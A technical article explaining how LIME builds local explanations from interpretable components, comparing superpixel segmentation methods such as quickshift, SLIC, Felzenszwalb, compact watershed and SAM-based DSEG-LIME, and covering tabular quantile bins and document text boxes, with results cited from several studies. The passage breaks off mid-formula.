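# Interpretable binary components in LIME: superpixels for images and quantile bins for tabular features

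## How LIME explains a prediction by switching parts of the input on and off

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with some parts switched off, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula that relates the model's outputs to the parts that stayed on. The explanation consists of the formula's numbers, one for each part. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited it by January 2025.

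An image classifier takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers and returns a probability for each class. A lender's model takes a row with income, age and outstanding debt and returns a risk score. A person who has to act on such an output may want to know which region of the photograph, or which figure in the row, it was based on. Examining the model's parameters seldom answers this question, because a modern neural network has far too many for anyone to follow. LIME instead treats the model as a black box, written f. It only submits inputs and reads outputs, so it works the same way for a neural network as for a random forest.

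A LIME explanation is local, meaning that it describes how f behaves close to one input, the explained instance (written ξ). Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature with great influence across a whole dataset may matter little in a given case, and vice versa.

### The procedure

LIME works with interpretable components, which are parts or properties of the explained instance that a person can name, such as a patch of an image or the fact that an income lies between two figures. A binary vector z has one entry for each of the d components, equal to 1 if the component is on and 0 if it is off. For the explained instance, every entry is 1. The procedure has seven steps.

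1. Choose the components.
2. Draw n binary vectors at random, z₁ to zₙ.
3. Turn each binary vector zᵢ into an input of the kind the model accepts. The result, xᵢ, is a perturbed sample.
4. Run the black-box model on every perturbed sample and record f(xᵢ). For a classifier, f(xᵢ) is the probability of one chosen class, and LIME explains each class separately.
5. Give each sample a proximity weight πᵢ, which is largest when every component is on and falls as more of them go off.
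6. Fit a surrogate model, usually a linear one with few terms, that predicts f(xᵢ) from zᵢ. Samples with a large weight count for more in the fit.
7. Show the user the surrogate's coefficients, written β. A positive coefficient means that the component pushed the output up, a negative one that it pushed the output down.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph containing an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network had given the photograph a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The patches with the largest positive coefficients for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which is a sensible reason for the mistake.

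Step 2 can be done in different ways. In the 2016 version, LIME first picks how many components to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. Knab and colleagues describe a version for images that switches each patch on or off independently. If each patch has an even chance of being kept, nearly every sample of an image with 60 patches keeps between 20 and 40 of them. The model then hardly ever receives an image close to the original, whereas the 2016 version produces such images far more often.

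Step 4 takes most of the computing time. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

### The objective

Formally, the explanation is the surrogate model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))².

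L is a weighted squared error. For each perturbed sample it takes the gap between the black-box model's output and the surrogate's prediction, squares it, multiplies it by the proximity weight and adds up the results. Note that f receives the real input xᵢ while g receives only the ones and zeros. The surrogate comes from a family of models simple enough to show to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues allow decision trees and rule lists but work with linear models, so that

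g(zᵢ) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the entry for component j in the i-th binary vector, βⱼ is that component's coefficient and β₀ is a constant.

The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For a decision tree, it might be the depth. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if at most K coefficients are nonzero and to infinity otherwise, which limits the explanation to K components. Finding the best K components exactly is intractable, so they approximate the solution in two steps. They first select K components with lasso regression, which drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those components by weighted least squares.

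The proximity weight has the form

πᵢ = exp(−D² / (2ν²)),

where D is a distance between the perturbed sample and the explained instance, and ν is the bandwidth, which decides how fast the weight falls. (The 2016 formula has σ² in place of 2ν², which changes only the scale.) When D is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two binary vectors, D² is just the number of components that are off.

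An invented example shows how the weight affects the explanation. Suppose a photograph has two components, an animal and the snow around it, and the model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.8 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. No linear formula can reproduce this, since neither component has any effect without the other. If all four on-off combinations occur equally often and count equally, least squares gives each component a coefficient of 0.4, and the surrogate predicts 0.6 for the original photograph instead of 0.8. With a bandwidth of about 0.85, each component switched off halves the weight, so the coefficients rise to 0.53 and the surrogate predicts 0.71. As the bandwidth shrinks further, both coefficients approach 0.8, the actual drop in the output when either component is removed from the original. The coefficients for the same model and photograph can therefore range from 0.4 to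 0.8 depending on the bandwidth, which the user may never have checked.

### Why the components are not the model's own features

The components in z can differ from the features the black-box model uses. A text classifier may represent words as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no individual meaning, and an image classifier works from three colour values at each pixel. A coefficient for the 37th coordinate of an embedding, or for the green value of one pixel, would mean nothing to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose components that people can understand. In one of their experiments, the black-box model was a random forest trained on averaged word embeddings, and LIME still explained its predictions in words. This approach also lets people compare two models with quite different internals, because the explanations of both can use the same components.

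Choosing the components beforehand limits what LIME can explain, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to a property of the whole image. Switching patches on and off cannot represent that property, however many samples LIME draws and however well it fits the surrogate, because the coefficients can only distribute credit among the chosen components.

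### Two translations

People read components, but the model takes inputs in its own format, so LIME needs a translation in each direction. Sokol and Flach (2024) study the components and both translations together as an "interpretable representation" in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*. The forward translation turns an input into a binary vector. It cuts a sentence into words, a photograph into regions or a numerical feature into ranges, and marks which are present. The backward translation turns a binary vector with some zeros into an input that the model can process, so that LIME can query the model on it.

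Text is the easy case because its components are words, and LIME can switch a word off by deleting it. The classifier can still process the shorter text.

LIME cannot switch off a region of an image by deleting it, because the classifier expects a value at every pixel. LIME has to paint something over the region, called the fill here, and the model may respond to the fill itself. Sokol and Flach call switching off an image region an ill-defined operation, but say that covering the region with a solid colour is a workable proxy.

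Numerical features pose a different problem, because a binary value doesn't identify a single number. In *bLIMEy*, a framework that splits LIME into interchangeable modules, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) give the example of a feature with the value 4, which falls in a range from 2 to 7. Translating the 4 into binary form gives a one. In the other direction, any number between 2 and 7 fits a one and any number outside the range fits a zero, so LIME draws a number at random. Sokol and colleagues argue that each binary vector should correspond to exactly one input, because otherwise the translation itself adds noise to the explanation. Words meet this condition, as do image regions once the user has fixed the regions and the fill, but ranges of a numerical feature do not.

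The meaning of "on" also differs between images and tables. In an image, a component that is on keeps its original pixels. For tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes a default procedure in which LIME picks a range at random for each feature, draws a value from that range, and records a 1 if that range contains the explained instance's value. A feature that is on has therefore stayed in its range but has usually changed its value, so a perturbed sample whose vector is all ones need not equal the explained row. Knab and colleagues describe a component marked 1 as "retained", which is accurate for words and image regions but too strong for these ranges.

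### What the 2016 paper specified and what the software added

Garreau and von Luxburg state that LIME was first proposed for text and images, and that the public code also has a version for tables. This matches the 2016 paper, whose example components are words and superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels). All its experiments use text or images, and it gives no procedure for cutting a numerical feature into ranges. Its closest example to tabular data is an opening illustration in which a model predicts flu and the explanation lists sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue, which are yes-or-no symptoms and need no ranges. An early README of the software, *lime*, covers only text classifiers, and later versions added support for tables and images. Tabular LIME's default quantile bins, which are ranges chosen so that each holds about the same share of the training data, therefore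 come from the code.

For images, Ribeiro and colleagues specified superpixels computed with "any standard algorithm" and greyed out when off, but left much of the rest open. The software fills in those details with the defaults below, which come from the package's documentation, *lime package*.

| Setting | 2016 paper, images | Software, images | Software, tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed samples | no fixed number | 1,000 | 5,000 |
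| Distance D | Euclidean | cosine | Euclidean |
| Bandwidth ν | left open | 0.25 | 0.75 × √d |
| Surrogate | lasso selection, then least squares | ridge regression | ridge regression |
| Most components in the explanation | K, set to 10 in the guitar example | 100,000 | 10 |

The cap of 100,000 for images is too high to have any effect in practice, so by default, image explanations lack the sparsity that Ω(g) was meant to enforce.

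The bandwidth for tables deserves a closer look. A sample with all d features off has D² = d, and its weight under the documented default is exp(−d / (2 × 0.5625 × d)), or about 0.41, whatever the number of features. The most distant samples thus still count for two fifths as much as the nearest, which is a loose sense of "local". (Garreau and von Luxburg print the default as √(0.75d), a slightly wider bandwidth, under which the figure would be 0.51.)

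The change of surrogate matters less. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients, but Garreau and von Luxburg found that with thousands of samples and the default penalty of 1, it gives practically the same result as ordinary least squares, except at small bandwidths. In their test with 5,000 samples, the coefficients shrank visibly when they raised the penalty to 1,000. The package also returns the surrogate's R², which measures how well the surrogate reproduces the black-box model on the weighted samples and so gives the user some check on local fidelity.

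The 2016 experiments support LIME better for some kinds of input than for others. To test whether explanations are faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, restricted so that each prediction used at most ten words. LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for the fitting procedure, but the components in that test were the model's own features and "off" meant a deleted word, so neither translation could introduce errors.

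For images, the main evidence is a study with 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow or background as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow. The explanations helped people notice a major fault that involved large, visually distinct regions. The study did not test how much the coefficients depended on how the images were divided into superpixels or on the grey that replaced them.

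Anyone who applies LIME to a photograph or a row of numbers must decide, before the fitting starts, what counts as a component and what the black-box model receives when a component is off.

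## How an image is divided into superpixels by colour and position

Single pixels make poor components for an image, for two reasons. First, there are too many of them. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176, so a surrogate model with one coefficient per pixel would have about fifty times as many unknowns as the software's default of 1,000 perturbed samples. Second, hiding one pixel hardly changes the model's output. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that the information in an image generally lies in the relationships between many pixels. A dog's ear is still recognisable with one pixel greyed out, so that pixel would get a coefficient near zero even if the ear had determined the prediction.

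LIME therefore groups neighbouring pixels into superpixels and switches each one on or off as a whole. The simplest segmentation is a grid of squares, but squares cut across the outlines of objects. The algorithms below group nearby pixels with similar colours, which often keeps a superpixel on one side of an outline. They don't use information about what the image shows, and they never query the black-box model.

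### Quickshift, the default

Vedaldi and Soatto proposed quickshift in *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking* (2008) as a general way to find clusters in data. In an image, each pixel is a point in five-dimensional space, with two dimensions for position and three for colour. The colours are usually in CIELAB, which has one number for lightness and two for hue, and in which distances between colours roughly match the differences people see.

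*How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation* (Garreau, 2022) describes the steps of quickshift as implemented in scikit-image, the Python library that LIME uses to divide images into superpixels.

1. Estimate the density around every pixel. The density of pixel p is a sum over the pixels q near it, P(p) = Σ exp(−(s² + r²c²) / (2k²)), where s is the distance between p and q in the image, c is the distance between their colours, r is a setting called the ratio and k is the kernel size. The sum covers a square window that reaches 3k pixels from p in each direction.
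2. Add a tiny amount of random noise to each density, so that no two are equal.
3. Link each pixel to its nearest neighbour of higher density within the window, where "nearest" takes both position and colour into account. A pixel with no denser pixel in its window is a peak and gets no link.
4. Cut every link longer than a maximum distance. Each group of pixels that remains connected is a superpixel.

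The links from each pixel lead uphill to a peak, and all the pixels that reach the same peak form one superpixel. A larger kernel size produces fewer superpixels because it spreads the peaks out. A larger maximum distance also produces fewer, because it leaves more links in place. A larger ratio gives colour more weight relative to position.

LIME's source code calls quickshift with a kernel size of 4, a maximum distance of 200 and a ratio of 0.2, unless the user supplies another segmentation function. Scikit-image's own defaults, listed on pydocs' *quickshift* page, are 5, 10 and 1.0. LIME's low ratio makes the algorithm quite tolerant of colour differences. For example, if two adjacent pixels differ in colour by 40 units, two fifths of the distance from black to white, each adds 0.13 to the other's density under LIME's settings, compared with 0.97 for two adjacent pixels of the same colour.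 Under scikit-image's defaults, the pixels that differ by 40 units would add practically nothing to each other's density.

LIME's maximum distance of 200 has no effect. With a kernel size of 4, the window reaches 12 pixels each way, so no link spans more than 17 pixels. The colours a screen can display differ by at most about 260 units, which the ratio reduces to 52. The longest possible link is therefore about 55, and step 4 cuts no links. The documentation of VLFeat, a computer-vision library that includes quickshift, suggests a maximum distance that is a small multiple of the kernel size, whereas LIME's is 50 times the kernel size.

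The number of superpixels depends on the kernel size, the image size and the image content, and the user cannot set it directly. Garreau worked out the expected number for a flat area, which has a single colour and slight random noise. Every pixel in such an area is about equally likely to be the densest in its window. LIME's window holds 25 × 25 = 625 pixels, so about one pixel in 625 is a peak. A flat image of 224 by 224 pixels would therefore yield roughly 80 superpixels, and a flat 12-megapixel image about 19,000.

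The same photograph can thus have very different components at different resolutions. In one of Garreau's examples, quickshift found 20 superpixels in a reduced copy of a photograph and 87 in the original, which was twice as wide and twice as high. Doubling the kernel size for the original reduced the number to 19. In Garreau's tests on three collections of real images, doubling the kernel size divided the number of superpixels by 3.7 to 3.8 on average, close to the factor of 4 that the theory predicts. These figures are for quickshift with no limit on the length of links, which is how LIME's default works in practice.

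The method also splits flat areas into too many superpixels. In a clear sky, for example, camera noise creates small random peaks in the density, and each peak becomes the centre of a superpixel. Garreau shows a photograph in which scikit-image's default settings split one fairly uniform rectangle into 56 pieces. An explanation of that photograph would have dozens of coefficients for an area that a person would call one thing.

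Quickshift does better at sharp borders. A pixel beside a border has similar neighbours on one side only, so its density is low and its link points away from the border. Garreau proved that this happens with high probability when the colours on the two sides differ by at least three times the kernel size. The proof assumes a kernel size of 5 or more, so it doesn't strictly cover LIME's default. If the same rule applied there, LIME's low ratio would require a difference of 60 units, more than half the distance from black to white. Many outlines in photographs are much fainter, so quickshift may extend a superpixel across them.

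By default, LIME draws a new random seed for the noise in step 2 on every call. Where all pixels have exactly the same colour, as in the white backdrop of a product photograph, the noise alone determines where the peaks fall. Two runs on the same image can therefore use different superpixels, even before LIME draws its random binary vectors. Fixing the seed prevents this.

### SLIC, Felzenszwalb's method and compact watershed

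SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) works in the same five-dimensional space, but the user chooses the approximate number of superpixels. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes how SLIC adapts k-means, a standard clustering method. For an image of N pixels and a target of K superpixels, SLIC places K centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/K). It moves each centre to the pixel in the surrounding 3 × 3 block where the colour changes least, so that no centre starts on an edge. It then assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in its vicinity, moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and repeats both steps until the centres settle. Finally, it attaches stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel.

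The distance that SLIC uses is

D = √(c² + m²(s/S)²),

where c and s are again the distances in colour and position, and m is the compactness. For 49 superpixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the spacing S is 32. A pixel 32 pixels away from a centre then counts as just as distant as a nearby pixel whose colour differs by m units. With a high compactness, the regions are close to squares of equal size. With a low one, they bend to follow edges. *Superpixels* (2016), a comparison of many such algorithms, found that raising the compactness makes regions more regular while sacrificing their fit to edges only gradually.

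Felzenszwalb's method treats the image as a graph that links neighbouring pixels and weights each link by their difference in colour. Every pixel starts as its own segment. The algorithm goes through the links from the smallest difference to the largest and merges the two segments a link joins if its difference is no greater than either segment's limit. A segment's limit is the largest difference among the links that formed it, plus a parameter called scale divided by its number of pixels. Small segments therefore merge easily, while large ones merge only across small differences.

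This method gives position no direct weight and doesn't keep segments compact. A smooth sky can merge into one region that covers a third of the photograph, while the grass below breaks into dozens of irregular pieces. Quickshift would cut the same sky into many parts. According to the scikit-image documentation, the user controls the number of segments only indirectly, through the scale, and their size can vary greatly with local contrast. *Superpixels* reports that, on visual inspection, neither this method nor quickshift follows boundaries adequately, so irregular segments don't necessarily fit the outlines of objects.

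Regions of very unequal size also distort LIME's proximity weights. The default distance for images depends only on the share of components that are off, so hiding a segment that covers the whole sky counts the same as hiding one that covers a blade of grass. The *image segmentation* page in the documentation for VisuaLIME, another implementation of LIME for images, warns that this distance works poorly when segments differ widely in size and recommends computing distances from the images themselves.

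Compact watershed starts from a map of how sharply the image changes at each pixel. It treats the map as a landscape, with ridges along edges and basins in smooth areas, and floods it from a set of starting points, or markers. The algorithm queues the pixels next to the flooded regions and adds them to a neighbouring region one by one, those in the smoothest places first, until the regions meet. In ordinary watershed, a region can spread a long way through a smooth area. The compact version also considers each pixel's distance from the region's marker, which keeps the regions similar in extent. The number of markers sets the number of regions, so the user can control both their number and shape, as with SLIC.

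### Granularity

The granularity of a segmentation is the number and size of the superpixels it produces. All four algorithms have settings that change it, and every choice has drawbacks.

Dividing an image into a few large superpixels groups parts of an object with its background. If one superpixel contains a wolf's muzzle and the snow behind it, LIME can only hide both together, and the superpixel's single coefficient cannot show which of them the model used. Collecting more samples doesn't help, because no sample separates the two.

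Using many small superpixels brings back the problems of single pixels. A linear surrogate with d components has d + 1 unknowns, including the constant, and needs more samples than that to estimate them reliably. Each smaller region also has a smaller effect, which is harder to distinguish from random variation between samples. A later section covers how using smaller superpixels affects the coefficients.

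In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how granularity affects run-to-run stability. They used LIME to explain a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. In one series of tests, they kept each block of text as a component and divided the rest of the page with finer and finer grids. They repeated LIME on the same pages and compared how the runs ranked the components, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The average correlation was 0.88 when the rest of the page was a single region, and it fell to 0.84 with a 4 × 4 grid, 0.76 with 10 × 10 and 0.62 with 30 × 10. Local fidelity also dropped, from an R² of 0.57 with the single region to between 0.24 and 0.33 with the finer grids.

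These results don't mean that coarse segmentations are better, because a segmentation with two regions would probably give very stable rankings but almost no information. The right granularity depends on the size of whatever the model responds to, which is usually what the user is trying to find out. A reasonable precaution is to explain the same image at two or three granularities and check whether the important areas stay in the same place.

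### Agreement with human markings

Schallner and colleagues made an early comparison of segmentation algorithms within LIME. They trained a ResNet50, an image-classifying neural network, to detect malaria in microscope images of blood cells. They used 26,758 training images, half of them showing infected cells, and the network was 96.4% accurate on test images. They then compared the algorithms on 100 test images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of malaria. The network classified 85 of these images correctly.

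For these 85 images, Schallner and colleagues compared the superpixel that LIME ranked highest with a reference area marked by hand around the sign of infection. They scored the match with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap.

| Segmentation | Mean Jaccard coefficient | Standard deviation |
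|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The default quickshift agreed least with the human reference and compact watershed agreed most. However, Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm except the default quickshift to maximise this score. Tuning alone raised quickshift from 0.52 to 0.89, while switching from tuned quickshift to compact watershed added only another 0.09. Most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table therefore comes from the settings, which is useful to know for anyone who runs LIME with its defaults.

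A low score may also reflect a superpixel's size more than its location. If a marked area of 100 pixels lies wholly inside a superpixel of 200, LIME has found the right place, but the Jaccard coefficient is only 0.5. The top scores are also questionable, because an overlap of 0.98 with almost no variation is surprising for a hand-marked area and a single superpixel. The paper doesn't specify whether the calculation counted background pixels outside both regions as matches. If it did, a small superpixel would score well almost anywhere in the image.

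Schallner and colleagues warn against generalising from malaria cells. They expect compact watershed, which produces small, even regions, to do worse where the relevant features are large and uneven, and think Felzenszwalb's method might do best there. A second case study, on stress in tobacco plants, produced no useful result because the network reached only 50% accuracy on test images.

An explanation can match human markings perfectly and still be incorrect. The markings record where an expert sees the parasite, but the network may have relied on something else, such as a stain or the outline of the cell. In the husky and wolf experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, the correct explanation highlighted the snow, so it would have scored near zero against a reference that outlined the animals. Choosing a segmentation because its explanations match what people expect can therefore hide the faults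 that LIME is supposed to reveal.

### Effect on the model's output

An explanation can also be tested against the model by covering parts of the image. If the explanation ranks the parts correctly, covering the highest-ranked ones should lower the model's output quickly, and covering the lowest-ranked ones should change it little. Pihlgren and Främling measured this with symmetric relevance gain. They covered each image in ten steps, from nothing to everything, once starting with the least influential pixels and once with the most influential. The score is the average probability of the original top class in the first series minus the average in the second, so a random ranking would score about zero.

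Papers on explanation methods usually present each method as a whole, with its own segmentation, sampling and way of calculating influence. Pihlgren and Främling separated these components and tested more than 300 combinations of them, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and three neural networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). The tests required close to a billion runs of the networks.

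The study compared two segmentations, a grid of seven by seven squares and SLIC with 49 centres. It calculated each region's influence using one of five methods. LIME uses a plain linear fit. SHAP uses a linear fit with different weights, which are meant to divide credit fairly in the sense used in game theory. PDA, RISE and CIU compare the model's outputs when a region is visible and when it is hidden.

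Pihlgren and Främling also varied smoothing. They covered regions with a solid colour that faded towards the edges, so pixels near the centre changed most. They then either gave all pixels in a region the same score, as LIME normally does, or gave each pixel an average of the nearby regions' scores, weighted by how strongly each region's cover had affected that pixel. The table shows average scores in per cent, where higher is better. It leaves out CIU, which they tested with fewer sampling schemes.

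| Regions and scores | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, smoothed pixel scores | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, smoothed pixel scores | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC raised LIME's score by 2.4 points when each region had one score. Smoothing the pixel scores added 1.8 points with the grid and 0.8 with SLIC. Within any row, the four calculations differ by at most 1.3 points. RISE outscored LIME whenever both used the same regions, but LIME with SLIC outscored RISE with the grid. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that studies which rank methods in their original packages may attribute differences caused by the segmentation to the calculation.

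The number of samples had a still larger effect on LIME. When each region had a 50% chance of being hidden in each sample, LIME's score averaged 6.8 with 50 samples, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. The low score with 50 samples is consistent with the fit having 50 unknowns, one for each of the 49 regions plus a constant. With as many unknowns as samples, a linear fit can match every output almost exactly, so its coefficients also reflect random variation in the samples. PDA and RISE, which only take averages, scored 16.0 with the same 50 samples.

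SLIC's advantage over the grid is good evidence that the shape of the regions matters, since both divide the image into about 49 parts. Because the number of regions barely varied, the experiment doesn't show how many are best. It also doesn't show how quickshift, LIME's default, would rank, because quickshift was not included, and its version of LIME had no proximity weights. Pihlgren and Främling did not test regions that follow whole objects, which squares and patches of similar colour can't reliably do. They also caution that a higher score may not make an explanation more useful to people.

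## Regions that follow objects, page layout or a person's choice

An algorithm that uses only colour and position cannot recognise that a zebra's black and white stripes belong to one animal. Regions that match whole objects have to come from a source that recognises objects, such as a neural network trained to outline them or the person who wants the explanation. On a scanned page, software that locates text can supply the regions.

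### Objects outlined by a segmentation model

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replaced LIME's colour-based algorithms with Segment Anything (SAM), a foundation model from Meta. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on data broad enough that others can use it for many tasks without retraining it. SAM outlines whatever lies at a given point in an image. The new method, DSEG-LIME (DSEG is short for data-driven segmentation), lays a grid with 32 points per side over the image and collects all the outlines SAM returns.

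LIME cannot use these outlines directly because it requires every pixel to belong to exactly one component, and the outlines overlap and leave gaps. For example, SAM may return a whole car, its door and its windscreen as three separate segments. DSEG-LIME therefore processes the outlines in four steps.

1. Discard every segment smaller than 500 pixels, about the area of a 22 by 22 square.
2. Arrange the remaining segments in a tree. For two segments s₁ and s₂, calculate the share of s₂ that lies inside s₁, which is |s₁ ∩ s₂| / |s₂|. If the share reaches a set threshold, s₂ becomes a part of s₁. For example, a door of 2,000 pixels with 1,900 inside the car has a share of 0.95.
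3. Keep the segments at the top of the tree, which are not part of anything larger.
4. Assign each leftover area to the nearest segment.

LIME then draws binary vectors and fits its surrogate model as usual. SAM has no further role, so the coefficients still depend only on the black-box model's outputs.

DSEG-LIME can use the tree to produce a second, more detailed explanation. It takes the segments with the largest coefficients, divides them into their parts and runs LIME again. In one example, EfficientNetB4, an image classifier, labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra as "zebra" with a probability of 0.17. The first round highlighted the whole animal, and the second highlighted the areas with zebra-like markings. For a photograph of a banana, both rounds gave the same explanation because SAM had found no parts to divide the banana into.

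This search can miss regions that affect the output. If one part of an object raises the output and another lowers it, the object as a whole may get a coefficient near zero, and the search will not examine its parts in the second round. The 500-pixel limit also merges very small features, such as a watermark, into their surroundings.

Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME with four colour-based algorithms on 100 images. They adjusted all five to produce similar numbers of regions, averaging about 21 per image, and used 256 perturbed samples for each explanation. Each explanation contained up to three regions with unusually large coefficients. The table gives the results for plain LIME and EfficientNetB4. The second and third columns count images out of 100, and higher is better. The fourth shows compactness, a measure of the explanation's size, and the fifth shows how much the coefficients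 varied over 16 runs, measured by their average standard deviation.

| Regions | Class stayed the same with only the explanation visible | Class changed with the explanation hidden | Size | Variation between runs | Mean user rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 77 | 72 | 0.17 | 0.010 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 0.12 | 0.011 | 1.99 |
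| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 3.25 |
| Compact watershed | 79 | 44 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 2.59 |

SAM's regions have a large advantage in only one of the two class tests. Hiding the explanation changed the predicted class for 72 images, compared with at most 44 for the other algorithms. This is probably because hiding one SAM region removes the whole object, while hiding three superpixels often leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise. DSEG-LIME's explanations were also larger, which makes this test easier to pass. In the other test, where only the explanation was visible, compact watershed did slightly better than SAM.

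The advantage also depends on the classifier. With ConvNext, another image classifier, hiding the explanation changed the class for 67 images with SAM's regions and 64 with SLIC's. Knab and colleagues also hid regions one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, until the class changed. On this test, where lower scores are better, plain LIME scored 1.12 with SAM's regions and 0.81 with SLIC's, but three modified versions of LIME scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with SAM's regions.

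Most of the advantage disappears in the second round, which used more detailed regions. Hiding the explanation changed the class for 45 images, compared with 39 for SLIC, and showing only the explanation preserved the class for 63, compared with 74 for SLIC. The large gain in the first round therefore seems to come from treating whole objects as single components.

For the user ratings, 87 people compared the five explanations for each of 20 images and judged which best fitted the predicted class. They had no information about what the classifier had used. Like the hand-marked malaria cells, the ratings therefore test how readable an explanation is, not whether it is correct.

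DSEG-LIME fails when SAM finds no objects. For a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, SAM returned the entire image as one segment, so LIME had no separate regions to compare. SLIC divided the same image into superpixels, as it would any image.

### Regions drawn by the user

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user choose regions by drawing an outline on the image or uploading one, such as a doctor's marking of a lesion. It then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, using k-means clustering, so no superpixel crosses the user's line. It suggests how many superpixels to use in each area so that they are the same size in both. The user can ask for more inside the outline if the object has fine detail and the background is plain.

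Hand-drawn outlines are useful where colour is misleading. On an X-ray, neighbouring organs can have almost the same shade of grey, and in a street scene, branches may cut a car into several patches. In one skin image from Hryniewska and colleagues, LIME's default segmentation divided the lesion into only two parts but cut the surrounding skin into much smaller ones.

LIMEcraft also lets the user recolour, enlarge, rotate, move or remove a region and see how the model's output changes. These edits can help separate the effects of the region's colour, shape and position, whereas a coefficient from switching the region on and off may show only that it matters. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this with a network that recognises seven kinds of skin lesion. The network gave one image a 55% probability of being an ordinary mole. After they changed the lesion's colour, the network gave a 99.8% probability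 of a different benign growth. Removing the hairs from the picture lowered the probability of a mole to 34% and made melanoma the most likely class. This example covers one image, and the network's accuracy was 64.6%.

The evidence that hand-drawn regions improve explanations is weaker. Hryniewska and colleagues added random noise to ten images of handwritten digits and found that strong noise changed LIMEcraft's explanations less than LIME's. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, because the user's outline stayed in place while LIME's superpixels moved with the noise. In a study with 20 participants, LIMEcraft was rated higher than LIME on every question, and people particularly valued choosing their own superpixels. They disagreed about whether editing images made a model's weaknesses easier to find. The study collected opinions and did not measure how many faults people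 found with each tool.

A user's regions also limit what the explanation can reveal. Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge that people will not mark something they do not expect to matter, such as a lesion they have overlooked. LIMEcraft still gives coefficients to the unmarked part of the image, but often divides it into larger pieces. Suppose a user outlines a horse and leaves everything else as one region. If the model relies on a photographer's watermark in the corner, the explanation will show that the background matters, but it will give the watermark, grass and sky a single coefficient. People often use LIME to look for faults that nobody has thought of, so it is safer to divide the background finely too.

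Hryniewska and colleagues also mention turning a heatmap from a method such as Grad-CAM into the outline. Grad-CAM uses a network's internal values to calculate which areas influenced the output, so the regions would reflect the network's behaviour more than the user's expectations. However, this requires access to the inside of the model, which LIME otherwise does not need.

### Text boxes and grids on scanned documents

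Scanned documents are difficult for colour-based superpixels because most of the page is white and the meaning lies in the text and layout. Telnoff and colleagues compared several ways of dividing such pages. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. These three categories have similar layouts, with tables and aligned blocks of text, and the network often confused them.

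Their document-based regions are text boxes, the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. They tested the text boxes alone, a 4 × 4 grid that ignores the content of the page, and the combinations of text boxes and grids described earlier. They compared these with quickshift and SLIC. They blacked out regions that were off and used a linear surrogate model without a penalty on large coefficients. The number of perturbed samples ranged from 100 to 8,000.

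Telnoff and colleagues used four measures. For run-to-run stability, they used the rank correlation between repeated runs, as in the granularity tests above.

For local fidelity, they used R². In LIME's weighted fit, it is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

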